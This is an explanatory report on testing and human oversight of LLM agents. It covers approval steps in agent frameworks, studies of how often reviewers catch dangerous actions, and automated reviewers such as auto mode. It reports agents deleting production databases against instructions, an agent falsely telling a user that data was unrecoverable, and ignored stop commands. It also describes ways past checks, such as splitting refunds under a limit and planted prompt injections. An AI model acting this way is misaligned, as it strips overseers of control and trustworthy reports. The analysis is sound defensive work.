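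Butler and Finelli also argued that redundancy does not avoid the problem. Two separately written programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together once in a million only if their failures were independent, and demonstrating that independence would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. The same caution applies when an automated reviewer checks an agent. If both are language models, one well-written prompt injection may work on both.

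Littlewood and Strigini showed that, without other evidence, a system that has run for a long time without failure has only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. For separate runs, if every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is treated as equally likely before testing, the probability that the next *m* runs are clean after *n* clean runs is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 500 clean test conversations, the refund agent has about an even chance of getting through the next 500, which is 72 minutes of work at 10,000 runs a day. Its chance of a clean first day is under 5%. The starting assumption is harsh, since nobody releases an agent they think is as likely to fail every time as never to fail. But a more favourable assumption has to be justified by something other than the tests, which was much of Littlewood and Strigini's point.

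Testing can feasibly support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for misdirected refunds, though it takes many runs. Rule 3, on customer data, is harder to support. A leaked address could lead to a customer's death, so a shop might reasonably want a failure rate near one in a billion. Supporting that rate would take three billion clean runs, or more than 800 years at 10,000 runs a day.

### Statistical certification

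Some researchers accept that they cannot rule out every failure and certify a failure rate instead. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that isolated failures are inevitable when a model accepts so many inputs, and that statistical certification is the strongest practical guarantee. Lumos is a small programming language in which a tester describes a distribution of prompts. The program draws independent prompts from that distribution, runs the model, checks each response and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of acceptable responses. The resulting certificate applies only to that distribution. One certificate covered driving scenes with right turns in the rain, where the vision model Qwen-VL gave safe answers at most 10% of the time.

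C3LLM, an earlier method that Lumos can reproduce, certifies a bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer at any point in a conversation. It generates these conversations by connecting harmful questions with similar meanings in a graph and following random paths through it, so that each question follows naturally from the last. This can expose a model that refuses a blunt request but complies after several related ones.

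*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt will pass a check. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one) instead of sampling responses. The program extends the most probable unfinished response first, checks each response it completes, and adds up the probabilities. If the responses that pass have a total probability of 0.70, those that fail have 0.20, and unfinished ones have the remaining 0.10, then the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.70 and 0.80. These bounds are certain for that prompt and that check, so they don't need a confidence level.

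Wadhwa and colleagues also combined the two approaches by running BEAVER on randomly drawn prompts. For five open-weight models, they certified with 95% confidence that the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing a private email address on at least 42% of a set of adversarial prompts.

These methods fix some of the weaknesses of ordinary testing. A program that draws prompts independently from a written distribution satisfies the assumption behind the bound, which 72 hand-picked scenarios do not. Anyone who doubts the distribution can read it and propose another. But Lumos and C3LLM still need about 3/*p* samples without a failure, so the 1993 argument still applies to them. They also cannot show that prompts from customers and attackers will follow the written distribution.

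In principle, BEAVER avoids the sample-size problem because it can account for rare responses without waiting for them to appear. So far its bounds are too loose to exploit this. On prompts meant to provoke toxic text, its average bounds for one small Qwen model put the probability of an acceptable response between 68% and 91%, a range far too wide to certify a failure rate of one in 100,000. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a shop that rents a model through a provider usually cannot obtain in full. The experiments stopped at responses of 16 or 32 tokens, and the computation required grows with length. A refund conversation runs to hundreds of tokens, with database results arriving in between, so BEAVER is not yet close to certifying the shop's agent.

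## How approval steps pause a run

If a shop cannot show that its agent almost never misdirects a refund, it can still have a person review the riskiest refunds before the money moves. An approval step pauses the run for this review. The pause is fairly simple to build, and the main frameworks implement it in similar ways. How useful it is depends mostly on choices the frameworks leave to the developer.

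### A $450 refund in LangChain

LangChain's approval step is middleware with a policy for each tool. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the policy can hold every call, let every call through, or apply a rule to the call's arguments. The shop lets `read_order` run freely and writes a rule for `issue_refund` that holds any refund above $200.

A customer's $450 armchair then arrives torn, and she asks for her money back on order 7314:

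1. The model requests `issue_refund` for order 7314, $450, to the Visa card on the order.
2. The middleware applies the rule. Because $450 is above $200, it interrupts the run before the function executes.
3. The framework saves the state of the run under an identifier for the conversation, so the wait can last for days.
4. The shop's own application shows the pending call to a supervisor. By default, the description consists of the tool's name and its arguments.
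5. The supervisor decides, the application sends the decision back with the same identifier, and the run resumes.

The supervisor has up to four choices. *Approve* runs the call as the model proposed it. *Edit* runs it with different arguments, such as $225 if the customer agrees to keep the chair at half price, and tells the model that a reviewer replaced the call. *Reject* skips the call and returns an error, with an optional reason. *Respond* also skips the call but gives the model the supervisor's text as a successful result. LangChain intends this choice for tools that ask a person a question, and warns against using it to refuse an action. If the supervisor responded "not yet" to the armchair refund, the model might tell the customer that her money was on its way.

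The framework checks the rule again when the run resumes, and this can cancel a rejection. For example, the rule might read the $200 limit from a settings file, and a manager might raise the limit to $500 while the armchair refund is waiting. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, the framework ignores her answer and sends the money, because $450 is under the new limit. LangChain tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call, but developers could easily miss this.

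A model can also request several calls in one turn. By default, the middleware presents them together and requires a list of decisions in the same order. A newer mode gives each call its own interrupt, which makes it harder to attach a decision to the wrong call. But if the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools may run while the framework still lists them as pending. Answering them again would run them twice, so a refund would be paid twice.

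### The OpenAI SDK and the reach of its guardrails

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or depending on its arguments. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that when the model calls a marked tool, the run records a request for approval instead of executing the call. At the end of the turn, the run returns its state and a list of these requests, called interruptions. The application approves or rejects each request and resumes the run from that state. This also works after a handoff, so the SDK would hold the armchair refund even if a reception agent had passed the conversation to the refund agent.

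The SDK's guardrails, automatic checks that can stop a run, apply more narrowly. Input guardrails run only for the first agent, so one attached to the refund agent would never check conversations that started with the reception agent. An output guardrail on the reception agent would not check the refund agent's closing message either.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail by default starts at the same time as the model, so the agent may already have run a tool when the guardrail stops it. Developers can make the guardrail finish before the model starts, but this slows the reply.

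Tool guardrails check each call before and after it executes, so they are better suited to calls with side effects. But they cover only functions that the developer has defined, not tools that run on OpenAI's servers or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing files. A developer can require approval for commands and file edits, but has to set that up separately.

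### What the developer has to decide

In both frameworks, a tool runs without approval unless the developer marks it as needing approval. A developer who adds a `send_voucher` tool and forgets to mark it lets the agent send vouchers unchecked. A third framework, Strands Agents, has a safer default. Its approval handler, described in *Human in the Loop*, holds every tool for approval except those on a list of exceptions.

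The drawback is the number of interruptions, which the frameworks offer ways to reduce. Strands has an optional setting that lets a person answer "trust", after which calls to the same tool skip the prompt for the rest of the session. The OpenAI SDK has a similar option that lasts for the run. Both apply whatever the tool's arguments are, so a supervisor who trusts `issue_refund` when reviewing a $210 refund also lets through a later one for $4,500.

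The developer must also control who can approve. In LangChain, an approval has no field for the approver's name. One sample in LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* labels a destructive database tool "Requires manager approval", but the label is only text on a screen, and the application decides whose approval to accept. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows how to record who approved an action and how to require several approvers. However, its sample approval screen passes the name "admin" no matter who clicks, so an application that copied it would log every approval under "admin".

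The same sample sets the amount on the approval card to zero, with a comment that the developer should replace it with the real figure. If the developer forgot, the supervisor would see a request to approve "$0". Raw arguments are better, but "order 7314, $450, Visa" does not show her whether the customer has sent a photo of the damage or already had a refund. LangChain lets the developer build the description from the call and the state of the run, so the shop could add the order history and the customer's own words.

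Systems differ in what they do when nobody answers an approval request. LangChain leaves the call pending. One Cloudflare example waits seven days and then raises an error, while another sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after a day. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels the action when the time runs out. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", which means blocking the action if the review times out. Blocking is sensible for refunds too, because the shop can still send a late refund but may not be able to recover a wrong one. But the customer has to wait, and the overeager agent in the coffee-machine example looked for another justification because its request went unanswered.

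### Meaningful oversight and recorded clicks

OpenAI's guide to approvals includes a short program that asks an agent to cancel order 123. The run pauses for approval, and the program then prints "Approval required" for each pending request and approves it. The code is only meant to demonstrate the interface, and a longer OpenAI example asks a person to type yes or no. Still, the short program completes every approval step without a person deciding anything, and a supervisor who clicks "approve" without reading the request leaves much the same record.

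For oversight to be meaningful, the approver must understand what the action will do, have the time and competence to judge it, and be able to stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more exact definition, and treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has:

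- *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would avert it;
- *self-control*, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which requires attention;
- *fitting intentions*, a genuine aim of reducing the risk.

A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work, gives no causal power. LangChain's reject button becomes a pseudo-option if the rule's result changes while the refund is waiting. Sterz and colleagues regard competence as something that helps a person meet the other conditions, rather than as a separate condition. Time pressure mainly reduces epistemic access, but in extreme cases, such as when a person has only a split second to override an output, it also removes causal power.

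The paper also uses the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. If the supervisor approved a bad refund because her screen showed "$0", she lacked epistemic access, so by that definition she was not morally responsible for the payment. The shop might still have her name in its log and be tempted to blame her.

Fitting intentions are easy to undermine by accident. A supervisor whose bonus depends on how many requests she clears has a reason to approve them quickly. Sterz and colleagues also point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may avoid overriding it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to prevent bad intentions but can encourage good ones by making the work motivating and satisfying.

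It is harder to stay attentive when reviewing the work of a reliable agent. People tend to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for information themselves, especially when the system performs well. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. If the supervisor has seen 200 sound refunds in a row, it is fairly rational for her to spend less time on the next one, but that refund may need careful review.

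The definition requires "sufficient" knowledge and power without saying how much is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues consider this vagueness necessary because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, but it makes the definition hard to audit. The shop can at least look for signs of failure, such as requests that the supervisor approved within two seconds or an approver who has never rejected anything. How often approvers catch a dangerous action has to be measured separately.

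### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns part of this into law for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the shop's refund agent probably falls outside it. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

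- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, except in some law enforcement and border uses.

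None of these duties apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Sterz and colleagues analysed the version of the article that the European Parliament approved in 2024. They found that it covers three of their conditions reasonably well but has little direct equivalent for fitting intentions. They also noted that it mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. This gap matters for agents because a supervisor who sees only a proposed refund cannot tell that instructions planted in the delivery notes led the model to propose it.

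Article 14 is also mainly about making oversight possible. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation could comply with both and still have a supervisor who does not read a particular request.

### Hard cases

An approval step controls only the calls that reach it. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, also deleted the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.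 The access tokens had broad permissions and Railway's interface did not require confirmation, so even a competent approver would have had no chance to review the deletion.

The shop could create the same gap. If its refund agent could run any command and find the payment service's password, the agent could send money without calling `issue_refund`, so the policy on that tool would not apply. To close the gap, the shop would have to keep the password where the agent can't access it.

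A series of calls that each look harmless can also get past the check. The agent could split the armchair refund into three payments of $150. Each payment is below $200 and complies with rule 1 as the shop wrote it, so the run never pauses and the supervisor has no chance to reject the refund. To catch the split, the rule would have to apply to the total of all refunds on the same order.

The reverse problem occurs when one approval covers several actions. In the OpenAI SDK, a single request from the tool that operates a computer can contain a sequence of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. OpenAI tells developers to handle both this format and an older one in which each request contains a single action. A screen built only for the older format might not show the approver every action she is approving.

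Changes after approval are harder to spot. LangChain runs an approved call with the arguments that the model originally proposed, so the model cannot change $450 to $4,500 after the supervisor has agreed. But the tool's code can change while the request is waiting, and the same arguments can then have a different effect. Suppose `issue_refund` takes amounts in cents, and the supervisor approves 45,000, or $450. If an engineer installs a version that takes dollars before the run resumes, the run sends $45,000. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state so that the application can resume it with the matching code.

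The facts can also change during the pause, for example if a colleague refunds order 7314 by telephone. One approval may also produce two payments. LangChain advises developers to place the approval step outside any middleware that retries failed tools, so that the reviewer doesn't have to approve each retry. If the payment service sent the money but its reply was lost, a retry could send the money again. A safer design would make each approval valid for one payment of a stated amount on a stated order, and check it against the shop's records immediately before paying. A formal proof could also refer to such an approval, because it is a definite event.

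In the last case, someone has mistaken an instruction for an approval step when no such step exists. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, under what he understood to be a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) adds that it had also been told to show every proposed change first. The freeze and the approval requirement seem to have existed only as instructions to the model, since nothing stopped the command when the model did not follow them.

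The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of the cause, particularly because the agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better recovery tools, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. The separation is the most relevant change because it limits what the agent can reach even if the model does not follow its instructions.

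Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. She had told it to "confirm before acting", which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to make room. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she believed compaction had removed her instruction. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

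Accounts differ on the damage. Yue wrote of the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Either way, she understood the risk better than most users would, but could not stop the agent when she needed to.

A policy in LangChain's middleware would not have disappeared this way, because it is part of the program rather than the conversation. Developers can check whether the framework is enforcing a pause by testing whether a deletion still waits for a person when the agent's instructions do not mention approval.

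## How often people catch dangerous actions

An approval step can work as intended and still let a dangerous action through because the person approves it. Anthropic measured how often this happens and published the result in August 2026, when it made an automated reviewer called auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

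Only 143 testers, or 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%), refused the command. The miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, was 86.4%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been reading less carefully from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was randomized or how many testers had reached 50 prompts when it appeared.

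Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a low figure, since it used the study to justify replacing manual approval. It published the results in a product announcement, without giving examples of the commands or reporting the share of harmless commands that testers refused. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a developer with a week of unsaved work on the machine would presumably look harder at a command that deletes files. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The study is good evidence that people who click through dozens of prompts miss most of the dangerous ones, but it is a poor estimate of how many bad refunds a shop's supervisor would catch.

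### Studies with higher and lower catch rates

No published study appears to have repeated this design independently. Several studies have measured something similar, and people did much better in two of them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Of these participants, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals may not have been oversights, since a participant who let the agent add $12 of travel insurance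 may have wanted it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested violations that are harder to see. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the forbidden actions in the study.

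| Study | Dangerous or unwanted requests | Share caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

Part of the difference probably comes from how common bad requests were. When a third or a half of all requests should be refused, participants soon learn to look for problems. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among what could be dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to real work. The wording also differed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, while Anthropic's testers read commands. A supervisor at the shop would see readable requests, as in Yan's study, but bad ones would be rare, as in Anthropic's. None of these studies separates the two effects.

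People do even worse when they aren't prompted for a decision. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. In the hiring task, a note hidden in a résumé could bias the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed a problem, and 2.7% identified the attack. In some scenarios, technical experts were more easily deceived than others because they trusted the agent's process and looked less at its output.

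### What a 97% approval rate means

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve them reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

The approval rate alone is not enough to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous command and refuses nothing else approves 99.9% of requests, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, which is why Anthropic planted one in its study.

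The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans and are willing to disagree. But a developer may reject a plan because it is too complicated or leaves out a feature, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

Users' settings are better evidence, because they show when nobody is reviewing the agent's actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts turned off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic blamed approval fatigue, in which people who constantly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention.

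### What developers say they do

Survey results are similar, although people may well overstate how careful they are. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

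Seventy-seven percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, a low average level of attention would matter less, because dangerous commands should get more attention than routine ones. Anthropic's testers do not seem to have picked out dangerous commands very well, but they were not working on their own systems.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully. Code review can also miss dangerous actions,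 because a command can expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Neither survey drew a representative sample, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

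### Habituation and automation bias

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for changes in individual reviewers' behaviour. They studied pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to public projects during seven months of 2025. Their data cover 11,429 reviews by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such requests.

Approval rose with experience, from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest. Reviewers' comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Splitting each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This comparison is coarser, but it depends less on the busiest reviewers, who could make up more of the latest tenth.

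General leniency does not explain the trend, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, meaning that repeated exposure dulls attention, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That is suggestive, but better code would have the same effect, since reviewers who find fewer faults approve more often and have less to comment on. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. Even in the latest tenth, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval.

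Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output unchecked, can add to habituation. An approval request encourages this bias because the agent has, in effect, already recommended the action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail, but they often missed silent ones and were often highly confident that the work was correct. In an earlier set of interviews, one user described how this develops: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

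A request to refund the wrong card is a silent defect. It has a valid order number, a plausible amount and no error message, so the supervisor has no cue to look more closely.

Oversight can still help people who would otherwise work alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 experiment, gave each participant eight web tasks to do alone and eight to do while overseeing an agent. (Hossain and colleagues summarise the result: overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative websites, but it narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.)

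### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that nobody had yet shown to be harmful.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had stopped reviewing actions and let them run without a prompt. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

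These reports cannot show how often people catch dangerous actions, because people rarely file a report when they refuse a bad command and nothing happens. They do show that a miss can cause some permanent loss, which happened in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

### How more review can reduce safety

If a reviewer's attention runs out, each additional request makes the others less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

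*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the request's position in the queue and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* requests. After that, the probability falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. A filter chooses which actions to send to her, starting with the most suspicious, and the rest run automatically. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through her queue, the model gives these results:

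| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 |
| 30 | 8 | 99% | 2.1 |
| 60 | 9 | 79% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 4.4 |

Sending every action to the reviewer lets through about twice as many dangerous actions as sending 30. Turan's own simulation of 125 deliberately difficult coding actions showed the same pattern. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through.

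This is a model, not an experiment on people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data, and without fatigue, reviewing everything would always be safest. The result depends just as much on the filter. If the filter chose the 30 actions at random, they would include only three dangerous ones on average and the other seven would run without review, which is worse than sending the reviewer everything.

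Assuming that a fresh reviewer is perfect also makes the benefit of a shorter queue look large. Suppose instead that she catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's study. About 8.9 of the ten dangerous actions would run if she reviewed all 100 actions, and 8.6 if she reviewed only 30, so the shorter queue would barely help.

An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the policy sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions raise the attack's success rate to 40%. If it sends 26%, the attack starts to work only at about 100 harmless actions.

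A company could measure its own reviewers' curve by copying Anthropic's method. The shop could occasionally show its supervisor a fake request, such as a refund to the wrong card, with the payment disabled, and record whether she refuses it. It would need more than a few of these tests, because even if she caught 20 out of 20, the 95% upper confidence limit on her miss rate would be 14%.

### What seems to help

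Evidence is mixed on whether asking people less often helps. In Yan's study, another group of 35 participants wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, telling the agent to allow, ask about or never take actions such as spending money. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that reviewed every action. Most of the rules told the agent to ask, and when it did, participants approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study does not establish the cause.

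Asking people to approve fewer actions is more likely to help if they are still asked about the right ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concluded this from simulations with an assumed level of fatigue. It also tested an agent that split a payment into small pieces, as in the earlier armchair example. The attack always succeeded when no rule limited the total and never succeeded when one did.

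Narrower standing permissions can also reduce prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a stated boundary instead of to everything a tool could do. The system removed some unnecessary prompts. In this small study, 13 of the 16 participants said they normally used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, which shows why the boundary matters.

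The case for better explanations is stronger. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people using each. Participants approved 55.0% of forbidden actions with the conventional screen, 43.3% when it included the exact arguments, and 32.5% when it also showed the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% with the last version, which connected the relevant steps in one sentence, for instance by explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

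That final improvement is uncertain because the interval for its effect includes zero. Most of the gain came from giving people more information, but the median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest screen, compared with 16 with the conventional one, and people refused slightly more harmless requests. The explanations were correct by design. In a separate test, the monitor meant to produce them detected 89% of violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes see a reassuring screen for a forbidden action.

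Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Li, Dai and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupted the user and were easy to verify. Yet most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). For the armchair refund, the shop could show the original payment method beside the proposed one, so the supervisor can spot a mismatch without opening the order.

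Reviewing plans would give people fewer, more meaningful decisions. It is encouraging that users rejected 39% of plans, but nobody seems to have measured how many dangerous plans they catch. An agent with a sensible plan can also take a bad step later. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) did not want to check every step, but checking only at the end left them searching through the whole history for the mistake. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred confirmations partway through a task, but this preference doesn't show whether such checkpoints make users safer.

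Making actions reversible depends least on a person paying attention at any one moment. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three it did not, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate of 99%.

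These tests did not measure whether real users would notice the damage in the final review, and automation bias could affect that decision too. But a user who misses a problem during the session gets a second chance to catch it before the original files change. A later review cannot undo some effects, such as the exposure of a password, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent reads sensitive files. The shop could likewise hold refunds and emails for an hour, so that a supervisor who realised in that time that she had approved the wrong card could still cancel the payment.

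## Automated reviewers in place of people

A company that doubts its supervisor's attention can use an automated reviewer, a model or classifier that judges proposed actions in place of a person. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on, while people got worse. But published estimates of the share it misses range from about 6% to 81%, depending on the test.

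According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a counterpart called Auto-review.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. In an incident that Anthropic recorded internally, the agent took such a request as permission to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would handle the run like this:

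1. The user's own rules come first. Anthropic says that rules forbidding an action, or requiring a person to approve it, still apply before the reviewer sees anything. Auto mode sets aside permissions broad enough to run any program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
2. Tools that cannot change anything run freely, so the agent can list the branches.
3. Edits to files inside the project also run without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can inspect them afterwards through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.
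4. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. The command to delete the branches goes here.
5. If the filter flags the command, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. It should block this one, because the developer may have meant only the branches on her own machine.
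6. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around it. It might delete only the local branches, or ask.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the run returns to a person. If nobody is there to ask, auto mode ends the run.

The limit in the last step matters because an agent that keeps trying gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, which is Anthropic's miss rate from March 2026, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

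The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, since these could lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic tried including both explanations and results, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

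A reviewer that isn't shown tool results can miss mistakes like the one in the case of the $989.70 tablet. It would see the customer asking for a refund to her credit card and a call to `issue_refund` that names the card, but not the order record, which shows that she paid with a gift card. It might even treat her request as authorisation. Ordinary code that looks up the order would catch the mistake.

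### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review relies more on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox limits which files Codex can change and which network connections it can open, and that actions within those limits get no review. When an action would exceed them, the agent asks for permission, and a separate Codex agent answers instead of a person.

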